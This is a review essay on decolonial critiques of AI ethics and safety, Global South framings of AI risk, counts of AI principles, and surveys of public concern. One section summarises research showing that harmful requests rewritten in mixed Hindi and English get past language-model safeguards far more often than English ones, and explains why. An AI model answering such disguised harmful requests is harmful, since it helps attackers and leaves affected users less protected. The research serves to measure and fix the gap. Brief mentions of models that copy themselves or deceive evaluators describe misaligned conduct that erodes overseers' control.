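Birhane objects to a business model, not to AI itself. One of the paper's positive examples is a machine-learning model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to diagnose disease in cassava plants.

The evidence that imports hold back local products is thin. Nigeria imported 90% of its software, according to a source the paper quotes, but a country with few software companies would import most of its software even if imports did no harm. The evidence on profit is better, though mixed. Birhane's main example is Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company, which made $620 million in 2019. Britain's Vodafone held 40% of the shares, but the Kenyan government held 35%, so much of the dividends stayed in the country.

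### The charge against ethics principles

Birhane argues that insisting on a single ethical framework for AI imposes one worldview on everyone. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) gave some early support for this in *Global AI Ethics*. Their team reviewed more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages and found that analyses of AI leaned towards American perspectives, although words such as "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places.

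One of their examples complicates the charge. A Saudi government service sent men a text message whenever a woman under their guardianship left the country. The software worked as intended, so an audit for errors or biased data would have found little wrong. The service would also have met a standard based on official local norms. Yet the Saudi journalist Safa Alahmad condemned it as Big Brother informing on her, an objection any European privacy lawyer would recognise. Respecting local values therefore still requires deciding whose values count.

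Birhane also complains that many AI ethics principles are utilitarian and so favor the majority over minorities. Bristow and colleagues found utilitarian thinking mainly in the safety camp. The complaint fits the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI poorly, because they are based on individual rights.

### The charge against safety

Mohamed and colleagues criticize the Asilomar AI Principles, the Future of Life Institute project that the EU's ethics group had praised. They accept that autonomous weapons and AGI safety are critical issues, but they object that the principles left out who would suffer first, since new military risks reach conflict zones in developing countries before anywhere else. They also ask whose values a system should have when researchers promise to align it with "human values".

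Safety researchers can reasonably describe extinction as a danger to humanity, since it would kill everyone. Speaking of humanity as a whole is harder to justify when someone is deciding how much of that danger to accept. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company judges whether its own model's risk of loss of control is acceptable. A Kenyan would bear that risk as much as a European but has no vote in Brussels and no seat on the company's board. Many safety researchers would agree with this criticism, and the 2023 pause letter said that unelected technology leaders should not be making such decisions.

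*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism to the most advanced AI systems. It applies the ideas of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter to AI safety. Wynter argued that Europeans had passed off their own conception of "Man" as the whole of humanity. The paper looks for points in AI development where that conception, and with it anti-Blackness, can enter.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) concentrates on resources. Training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027, and only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu therefore set standards that others have to follow, and the countries where leading developers are based have the dominant influence over both ethical principles and technical standards. Okolo and Raji call this dependence "technological colonialism".

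Birhane's argument about dependence is stronger for frontier models, because a small Kenyan team that can build a cassava model can't build a rival to GPT-6. But Okolo and Raji overstate the dependence when they call these countries "subservient", since they also report growing AI capabilities in India and a continental strategy that African experts helped to write.

### How much of this is AI ethics

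The ethics camp routinely studies most of the harms in this literature, including low pay, surveillance and biased decisions. Mohamed and colleagues present their ideas as an addition to the debate on fairness, accountability and transparency. William Isaac, one of Mohamed's co-authors, and Birhane both co-wrote a taxonomy of language-model risks that appeared at FAccT, the ethics conference, in 2022.

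The overlap with the ethics camp is partial. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, also co-wrote that taxonomy, and Isaac and Shakir Mohamed wrote *Decolonial AI* while working at DeepMind. *Decolonial AI* treats technical safety as part of a decolonial practice and calls for more research on value alignment. Birhane presented *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019) at a workshop at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, and Couldry and Mejias mostly write for media scholars.

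Suppose an American company pays its Nairobi labellers well, passes a bias audit in Swahili and proves that people can always shut its model down. The safety camp and ethics researchers who care mainly about unfair outcomes would have little left to object to. A decolonial critic would still ask why the company alone decided what the model may say in Swahili. Ethics researchers who want affected people to have a say in design would ask the same question, so on this point they are hard to distinguish from decolonial critics.

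The critique therefore covers subjects close to those of the ethics camp, but its question about who decides applies to both camps. Someone can also accept the critique and still take catastrophic risk seriously. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), for example, defines safety to cover both ethical and existential risks.

### Whether the word fits

The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord object to the term "data colonialism". They argue that data collection lacks the brutal physical violence of colonial rule and that "data extractivism" describes it well enough. Kate Crawford has argued that the colonial comparison can hide parts of the history it invokes. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers also ruled through law and science, and that appropriation was always the core of colonialism. Mejias (2019) adds in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* that even privileged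 users can learn from people who have resisted colonialism for centuries.

This reply will persuade only readers who already accept the second premise. And if colonialism doesn't require violence and its victims can live anywhere, the word no longer distinguishes a Facebook user in New York from a Kenyan farmer whose land the British seized. This objection applies less to coloniality, because the term means only that the effects of colonial rule persist.

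Some disputes over foreign platforms do involve killing. Petitioners before Kenya's High Court allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* how a group of men shot Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. But the petitioners accuse Meta of spreading incitement and failing to remove it, which is closer to recklessness than to conquest.

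### What Kenyans decided

The sociologist Antonio Casilli warns that loose talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as victims incapable of change or choice. Kenyan workers, judges and politicians have in fact made different choices about Meta.

Nothias, of New York University, describes the lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over pay, working conditions and the lack of psychological support. Another 183 moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. A Kenyan labour judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) reports an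 April 2026 ruling in favour of 187 former moderators.

The government, however, wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively sided with Meta, according to Gathimba. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the dispute over Sama reached the president, and that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are expanding their presence in Kenyan state bodies without telling the public.

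Ministers have a reason to want the jobs. Sama told the Associated Press (2026) that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, although the moderators dispute that the support was adequate. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that data labelling can bring economic development and flexible work.

A decolonial critic can accept all this and reply that Kenyans had few options to choose from. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a contract. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down by November. The workers could lose their employer even if they won in court, while Meta could take its business elsewhere. The same events can also be used to argue the opposite, that the lawsuits deprived Kenyans of jobs they wanted. Both readings assume that Kenyans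 acted for themselves, but they differ on how much bargaining power Kenyans had.

### Who teaches the critique, and who can use it

Much of this literature comes from universities in rich countries. Couldry works at the London School of Economics and Mejias at the State University of New York, and Birhane, who was born in Ethiopia, wrote the 2020 paper in Dublin. Nothias gave his account of the Kenyan lawsuits at a conference on decolonial law in Montreal. Where these authors work matters more to whether their arguments are sound than it normally would, because they insist that it makes a difference who produces knowledge and where.

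They can reply that the main ideas came from the south, starting with Quijano. *Against decolonial reductionism* goes back to Latin American thinkers such as Paulo Freire and Jesús Martín-Barbero, and warns against the fashion for using decolonial ideas loosely. Halkort's *On the Coloniality of Data Relations* calls for studies of particular places and includes one of early data collection in historical Palestine. These are good corrections to the scholarship, but they don't give a labeller in Nairobi more influence over it.

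Governments can also use the language of colonialism to protect themselves. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on cross-border data flows. Mohamed and colleagues present this as resistance to a text that ignored those countries' interests. They may well be right, but greater national control over data can also give the state more power over its citizens. The same paper lists India's Aadhaar identity system and Delhi's predictive policing as examples of algorithmic oppression, which an Indian official could leave out when quoting its account of the G20 refusal.

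The critics also fault governments in the Global South. Birhane attacks the spread of facial recognition in Harare, Kampala and Johannesburg, and warns that Kenya's plan for biometric identity cards could shut out minorities who have long struggled to get birth certificates, leaving them unable to travel or find a job.

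## How policy communities in Africa, India, Latin America and Southeast Asia group AI risks

Decolonial critics ask who decides which AI risks matter. Governments, regional bodies and think tanks in Africa, India, Latin America and Southeast Asia have begun to write their own lists of risks, which differ too much to form a single "Southern view". Some African researchers treat foreign data centres as a threat to sovereignty, while India's government is trying to attract the companies that build them. Brazil's Senate has passed a detailed AI bill, but Argentina's government wants to deregulate.

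### Africa: an international scheme with different contents

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025, sorts risks into three classes from the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, call that report the gold standard in the field but weigh some risks very differently.

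Their first examples of malicious use involve governments. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear abuse by a government with a poor human rights record. The same category includes "external influence", meaning dependence on American and Chinese companies for cloud services and data centres. It does not list biological and chemical weapons separately, although the EU's Code of Practice requires every frontier developer to assess them.

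Loss of control shares a heading with militarisation, but the text under it is about armed groups that might hijack an army's AI-enabled weapons or use open models for propaganda, neither of which requires an AI system to disobey anyone.

The malfunction category covers only reliability and bias. A power cut can stop a diagnostic tool during an examination, and models trained on Western data may fail African patients. The main systemic risks are to jobs and the environment. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, many of whom do entry-level work that AI can take over. One dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and demand for new AI hardware will add to such waste.

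The African Union had grouped the risks differently a year earlier. According to Okolo and Raji, its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 divides them into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values.

| Risk | African agenda, 2025 | African Union strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Malfunction | System-level |
| Unemployment | Systemic | Structural |
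| Electronic waste, emissions, water use | Systemic | Environmental |
| Misinformation | Malicious use | African values |
| Harm to women | Malicious use (online abuse) | Structural (gender equality) |

The agenda mostly groups risks by their cause, and the strategy by what they damage. Neither has a separate category for ethics. The strategy does treat safety separately, but only as one of 15 areas for action. In that area, it calls for technical standards, a yearly conference and an expert group on peace and security.

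The agenda ends with a five-part plan:

- AI rules based on human rights
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of ten years or more

The first item resembles the concerns of AI ethics campaigners, and the second those of AI safety researchers. The proposed institute would test African models and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. It would have little existing work to build on, since an index with data up to November 2023 found activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only country with evidence from all three of government policy, government action and non-state groups.

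### India: a declaration without the word "safety"

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The New Delhi summit had three themes, called sutras (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, called chakras. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

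The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) covers skills, access, energy, science, shared computing resources, economic growth, and "secure and trusted AI". India's working group on the last subject had "safe" in its title and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration instead welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons".

The declaration also lacks the ethics camp's vocabulary, with no mention of bias, discrimination, privacy or human rights. It is mainly about who gets to use AI and share in the benefits, so activists from either camp would find little in it to enforce. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) calls the declaration's commitments "minimal and operationally thin".

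The omission of "safety" is weak evidence of the Global South's views, because the 90 countries on the ministry's list include the United States, Britain, China, Russia and all 27 members of the EU, but not Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina or Malaysia. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier, and both had since removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington could accept the Delhi text because it is voluntary. It also describes how the American delegation presented American chips and models as a route to "strategic autonomy", which is nearly the opposite of sovereignty as the African agenda uses the term.

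People still discussed safety at the summit, but mostly outside the declaration. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session on how developing countries could help write safety standards rather than only receive them. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that side events have become meeting places for both the ethics and safety communities as the official programme narrows. Its examples include a symposium on participatory AI and a separate event called AI Safety Connect, so the two communities may have met separately.

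Research ICT Africa, a think tank, also complains that global safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms such as targeted hatred and discrimination. This is close to the distraction argument, but the think tank proposes a different "safety agenda", with accountability from a system's design through to its use. One of its researchers co-wrote the African agenda, as did Rachel Adams, who said in Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down". The safety camp also demanded a slowdown in its 2023 pause letter, but Adams's reason was that people should ask whose idea of the pace of progress everyone is following.

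### Latin America: rights first, safety undefined

Spanish has no exact equivalent of "AI safety", as the Argentine researcher Maia Levy Daniel pointed out at an event transcribed in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (Brookings, 2025). The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security, so it shares some of the ambiguity of 安全. The event opened a project by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on what safety means in the "global majority", roughly the countries outside the West and its allies.

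Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, explains that safety in Latin American bills usually means any duties that reduce harm and protect human rights, such as risk assessments, transparency and human oversight. Most bills don't explain how to carry out these duties. The main exception is Brazil's bill, which gained a specific section on safety and a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's impact over three years of discussion. Levy Daniel sees safety requirements spreading through the region, though unevenly.

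On safety, Latin America's regional documents lag behind the bills. Two ministerial summits on AI ethics, which UNESCO helped organise, produced two declarations and a plan of action, none of which mentions safety, according to Levy Daniel. The region therefore has an official forum for AI ethics but not for AI safety, which is some evidence that the two are discussed in separate venues.

Latin America may also have a version of the Anglophone dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the mainstream debate is about bias, jobs, surveillance, data extraction and sovereignty. Debate about existential risk is only beginning, and people already disagree about whether the subject belongs in the region's discussion of AI. The survey places critics in the tradition of Timnit Gebru, co-author of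 the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, at one end of this disagreement. The survey is written from the safety camp's side, so it may make the dispute look more prominent than most Latin Americans would find it.

### Southeast Asia: scams, missing out and a shared network

Southeast Asian governments haven't agreed on what AI safety means either. Jam Kraprayoon, who works on AI and national security, told the Brookings event that the term is often applied to older policy concerns, such as protecting children online. The policymakers Kraprayoon had spoken to worried most about being left behind.

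Kraprayoon's own concern is that frontier models will help criminals. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people, and AI could write their messages and clone voices. A safety researcher would class this as misuse of advanced AI, but it is also a present harm with identifiable victims. Kraprayoon proposed that safety testers learn from people in the region how the gangs work.

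Southeast Asia's main document on the subject, a declaration that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2025) adopted on 26 October 2025, uses the word "safety" and creates an AI Safety Network. Most members can't staff a national AI safety institute, so they will share a secretariat, which The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports will be in Kuala Lumpur. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists policy guidance, shared expertise and best practice among the network's tasks.

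In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), described the ASEAN AI Safety Network as a way to institutionalise "AI safety, ethics, and governance principles". Malaysia, which led the effort, counted the network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). One small body therefore has to serve safety, ethics and economic policy. It could bring these concerns together, or neglect whichever has the weakest sponsor.

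There was also some hostility to the safety camp at the Brookings event, where Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher based in Australia, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" that ignores present harms. Kraprayoon didn't address this. The speakers argued longest about whether every country should build its own computing infrastructure. Kraprayoon doubted that they should, because chips improve so fast that new data centres might be obsolete on completion, and compared AI to a vaccine that a few countries develop and everyone can use. Kereopa-Yorke replied that a country that relies on foreign AI gives up some control over how its people see reality, and Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, agreed. This dispute was over sovereignty, and neither position belongs to the ethics or the safety camp.

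### What a wider word leaves unsettled

In these documents, "safety" has come to cover online abuse, electronic waste, lost jobs and foreign control of data. Ramlal would add cultural identity and economic resilience. The African agenda defines AI safety as a field concerned with the harms of frontier models, but many of its examples, such as police cameras, do not involve frontier models.

There are good reasons to define AI safety more broadly than protection from rogue AI. A government that uses only the narrow definition may see no reason to fund safety work, and people who suffer from disinformation in Oromo or Kiswahili can fairly call it a safety problem. The broader definition also makes a joint institute possible.

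But that institute would still have to set priorities. If it had ten staff, testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities might occupy most of them, and so might monitoring false election stories in 25 languages. Calling both "safety" puts them in one budget but doesn't settle which comes first, so ethics and safety researchers could have the same argument within the institute.

### Filters that fail in mixed Hindi and English

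Many Indians switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise experiments, mostly their own, on how this affects language models. Harmful requests in plain English got past the model's safeguards in about 9% of attempts. Requests rephrased in mixed language got past them in about 69% of attempts, and in more than 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases.

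The cause seems to be how much weight the model gives to each part of a text. In an English request, a word such as "violence" gets enough weight to trigger a refusal. In a mixed sentence, more of the weight goes to harmless fragments, so the model answers. Correcting the weights recovered about 80% of the lost protection. If the same recovery applied to the average figures, roughly 21% of attempts would still succeed, more than twice the rate in English. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

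Banerjee and colleagues call this a matter of fairness and participation. The weakness also appears in ordinary messages, so people who write this way every day get less protection even when they aren't trying to trick anyone. A safety researcher would worry more about deliberate attackers, who need not be Indian, since anyone can have a request rewritten in mixed Hindi and English.

Suppose a company improves its English safeguards until only 2% of attacks succeed, while 69% of attacks in mixed-language text still do. The gap between the two groups of users grows from 60 percentage points to 67, which the ethics camp would call unfair. The safety camp gains almost nothing, because attackers can use mixed-language text. Both camps would tell the company to fix its mixed-language safeguards first.

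The two camps' interests overlap less on cultural harm. In another experiment across 11 cultures, models that passed standard tests for toxic language still gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful. Banerjee and colleagues reduced these harms by training models on local people's judgements, and they want local communities to help define them. Someone who mainly fears a pathogen could accept the attention fix and see no need for this work on cultural harm.

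At the New Delhi summit, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, pledged to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the companies' pledges as "safety commitments", while Singh and colleagues classify the language pledge as inclusion.

### Whether the categories are borrowed

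These communities are small and have foreign partners, so their categories may reflect what donors and colleagues abroad think. The Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is* (2024) reports that African countries produced 2% of a collection of more than 470 sets of AI rules and principles, and Latin America and the Caribbean 5%. With so few documents, a few well-connected people could write much of what appears to be a region's view.

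There is also direct evidence of borrowing. Five of the African agenda's 25 authors list a European university or a Canadian research funder as their institution, and the agenda says that experts in the diaspora do much of the work on AI safety in Africa. Levy Daniel finds the EU AI Act's influence throughout Latin American bills. The Brookings project began in Washington, and Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* (2025) asked contributors how their regions were questioning Western definitions, which made them likely to report a contrast.

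Borrowed headings can still cover local priorities, however. If the African agenda had simply copied the safety camp, it would presumably give more prominence to weapons and to models that don't follow instructions, and it wouldn't list foreign cloud companies under malicious use. The African Union's four groups are even harder to explain as borrowed, especially the one for African values. The emphasis on human rights does come partly from abroad, through the UN and European partners, but Ugandan activists also have their own reasons to fear police cameras.

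Some of the vocabulary may be tactical. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and a government that wants the network to discuss electronic waste or language coverage has to present it as a safety issue. Conversely, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) presents safety spending as a condition for lasting development. Joanna Wiaterek and Sumaya Nur Adan also co-wrote the African agenda, which puts human rights first.

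Funding may influence which AI risks receive attention more than terminology does. The African agenda calls for funding from companies and non-profits, and whoever funds the proposed institute will have a say in whether it tests frontier models or tracks disinformation in Kiswahili.

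## How guidelines and public opinion group AI concerns across countries

A close reading of policy documents shows how particular ministries and committees combine AI risks, but not whether those documents are typical. To find out, some researchers have collected statements of AI principles from many countries and counted what they mention. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people how they feel about AI. Both methods are better at measuring how common a concern is than at showing whether people with one concern also have another, which matters more for judging whether camps exist.

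### Two counts of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 sets of principles and guidelines from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. They labelled the contents by hand and grouped the labels into 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) appeared in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

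*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries, by merging two existing inventories and searching the web for more. Ten researchers divided up the documents, and one person then reviewed all 200 to keep the standards consistent. The five most common principles were transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and a combined category for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. The combined category appeared in 78% of the documents.

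| | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 200 |
| United States | 20 | 58 |
| Britain | 14 | 24 |
| Japan | 4 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 11 |
| Africa and South America | None from national bodies | Under 4.5%, including Oceania |

The American and British share barely changed, from 40% of the smaller collection to 41% of the larger one. Language explains part of this. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Jobin and colleagues accepted documents only in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Corrêa and colleagues replaced Italian and Greek with Portuguese and Spanish, so a Chinese or Korean text qualified only if someone had translated it. They warn against concluding that people in countries missing from the collection don't discuss AI ethics, since the discussion may take forms other than a published list of principles.

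### How often fairness and safety appear together

Neither team reports how many documents mention both fairness and safety. Of the 84 documents, 68 mention fairness and 60 mention non-maleficence, so between 44 (68 + 60 − 84) and 60 mention both.

Even those 44 documents may have little to do with the AI safety camp. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under non-maleficence if it mentioned safety, security or the prevention of harm, and the harms were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury. A single promise not to harm anyone through discrimination could therefore place a company's document under both headings.

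In a smaller comparison, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) marks which of 21 well-known guidelines discussed each of about 20 issues. An issue normally counted only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph. The table has one row for fairness and another for safety and cybersecurity, so the guidelines can be sorted by whether they discuss each.

| | Discusses safety | Doesn't discuss safety |
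|---|---|---|
| Discusses fairness | 12 | 5 |
| Doesn't discuss fairness | 3 | 1 |

Fairness appears in 17 of the 21 guidelines and safety in 15. Both appear in 12, about as many as we would expect if the two were unrelated (17 × 15 ÷ 21 = 12.1), so the overlap isn't evidence that the two concerns belong together.

Among the exceptions, the guidelines that discuss fairness but not safety are three reports by AI Now, a statement by the research community that studies fairness in machine learning, and a guide by IBM. Those that discuss safety but not fairness are OpenAI's charter, a report on malicious uses of AI whose contributors included research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, and the principles of a technology industry association. Several of these documents come from organisations central to either the AI ethics or the AI safety camp in the United States and Britain.

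The EU's guidelines, the OECD's principles, the Beijing AI Principles and the Montréal Declaration all discuss both ethics and safety concerns. So does the Obama administration's report, which suggests that the type of author matters more than the country. A government or intergovernmental body usually tries to cover everything its public might worry about, while an advocacy group can specialise.

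### Two researchers' views of the missing risk

Hagendorff found it striking that none of the 21 guidelines discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats. That claim seems too strong. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists an earlier review by the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi and colleagues, who examined 27 sets of principles in 2018 and included AGI and superintelligence as one of their ten themes, alongside fairness and safety.

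Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen in Germany, suggested that the guidelines left the subject out because people with a technical background had written most of them, and that "real" experts regarded strong AI as rather absurd. His explanation resembles the Anglophone dispute more closely than anything in the counts does. It may also have come from the United States, since his source for the experts' view was Ryan Calo, the American legal scholar who co-wrote the 2016 article on misplaced fears about AI.

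Corrêa and colleagues, most of whom worked in Porto Alegre, Brazil, noticed the same gap but took the opposite view. They complained that people often dismiss terms such as "safety" and "alignment" as not serious, and cited several safety organisations as examples of real work on the problem. Their paper was a review of AI ethics, which is some evidence that the two subjects can interest the same people in Brazil.

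They also sorted the documents by time horizon. About 47% covered only short-term problems, 52% covered both short-term and long-term problems, and under 2% covered only long-term ones. The long-term subjects included job losses, damage to the environment and the need to update schools, so the 52% is not a count of documents that address loss of control.

### What has changed since those counts

Both counts cover an earlier period. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* dates the documents in the larger collection from 2014 to 2022, and nearly two thirds of them appeared between 2017 and 2019. All of them came before the pause letter, and almost all came before ChatGPT.

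A newer count, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), covers documents up to August 2025 but is much smaller, with 13 texts from international bodies such as the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the UN. Eight are from the EU, and only the EU's AI Act is binding. Because the count includes no national documents, it can't be used to compare countries. In the far larger collection that the Global Observatory cited in 2024, the regional imbalance has persisted, with few texts from Africa or Latin America.

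Official documents have changed more clearly. Under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, developers should check whether models can copy themselves, and China's 2026 safety framework covers models that deceive their evaluators. Categories such as "non-maleficence" or "reliability and safety" would hide this change, because a warning about self-copying models and a promise to keep hackers out could both count as safety. No published count seems to separate these two concerns and record how often each appears alongside fairness.

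### Why a shared document doesn't mean a shared community

Two organisations can use the same word for different aims. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of fairness, which the Internet Society connected with economic opportunities for everyone and a New Zealand group connected with systems that don't unjustly harm people. In one text, "human-centred" AI should benefit people in general, while in IBM's guide, designers should follow the values of their own user group. Someone counting principles would put each pair in the same category.

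Organisations also share experts and copy each other, as the EU, the OECD and the G20 did in 2019. Three documents that list both safety and fairness may therefore come from one discussion among a few dozen people.

About two thirds of the documents in the larger collection name no authors, so it is usually impossible to check directly whether a document brought the camps together. Agreement on principles also doesn't show what people do afterwards, since two teams could sign the same list and still publish, raise money and hold conferences separately. Hagendorff concluded that guidelines mostly have no effect on how people develop AI, and *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) likewise finds little evidence that they have changed the design of AI systems.

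### How much people worry and which worries go together

Surveys can reach far more people than these documents represent, but most of them measure the share of people in a country who are concerned about something. That share doesn't show whether concerns cluster, which depends on whether the people who worry about one risk also worry about another.

Suppose pollsters ask 100 people in each of three invented countries whether they worry about biased AI and whether they worry about losing control of AI. In each country, 80 worry about bias and 80 worry about loss of control.

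| | Both | Bias only | Loss of control only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Country B | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Country C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −0.25 |

In all three countries, 80% of the public worries about bias and 80% worries about loss of control, but the two worries overlap differently. In Country A, whether someone worries about bias doesn't help predict whether they worry about loss of control. In Country B, most people worry about both or neither. Country C comes closest to having two camps, since everyone who doesn't worry about one risk worries about the other, but even there 60% worry about both.

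Country C's correlation of −0.25 is the lowest possible when 80% of people hold each worry. If only half held each, the correlation could fall to −1, with two groups of 50 who share no worries. Yes-or-no questions are therefore bad at detecting camps in countries where a large majority holds each worry. Asking people which risk the government should spend money on first would work better, because they couldn't choose both.

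Comparing national averages has the same limitation. Even if many people worry about bias in the same countries where many worry about loss of control, these could be different people within each country.

### What the large surveys measured

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States how the growing use of AI "in daily life" made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

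| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 49% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 11% |
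| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

Levels of concern don't separate English-speaking countries from others. Italians and Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans, and more concerned than the British. Respondents also weren't asked what concerned them, so an Italian who feared for her job and an American who feared extinction would have given the same answer.

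Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and asks about excitement and nervousness separately. The two feelings are now almost equally common, and Ipsos finds that people often feel both. Among people under 35, the averages are 56% excited and 52% nervous, according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Those figures alone show only that at least 8% feel both, so Ipsos must have compared individual respondents' answers. Comparing answers about two specific worries in the same way would help show whether people divide into ethics and safety camps, but the survey treats nervousness as a single general feeling.

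GZERO Media (2026) reports on a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. But "AI development" could cover any concern from either the ethics or the safety camp.

*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) describes regional worries in more detail, such as technological dependence in Africa and state surveillance in the Middle East. Frimpong reviewed 150 publications, searching only in English, and did not survey the public, so the paper mostly shows what scholars have written about these regions. It lists bias and existential risk together as Western concerns and does not mention any conflict between the people who hold them.

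No multi-country survey seems to have published correlations or a factor analysis (a method for finding groups of answers that vary together) showing whether people in each country who worry about bias also tend to worry about loss of control. Public opinion data therefore can't yet show whether the Anglophone split exists among the public elsewhere.

### Single-country evidence on clustering

A few single-country studies come closer. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany about AI's risks in five areas: the economy, international security, the capacity of the state, election campaigns and existential threats. The answers formed a fairly consistent scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. For five questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of answers, so people who worried about one of these risks tended to worry about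 the others.

Worry about existential threats probably correlates with the other four concerns to some extent, but alpha doesn't prove it. Alpha would be the same if existential worry were unrelated to the other four and those four correlated with each other at about 0.82. That is unlikely, because survey answers on such different subjects rarely correlate so strongly. The separate correlations, which the study doesn't publish, would settle this.

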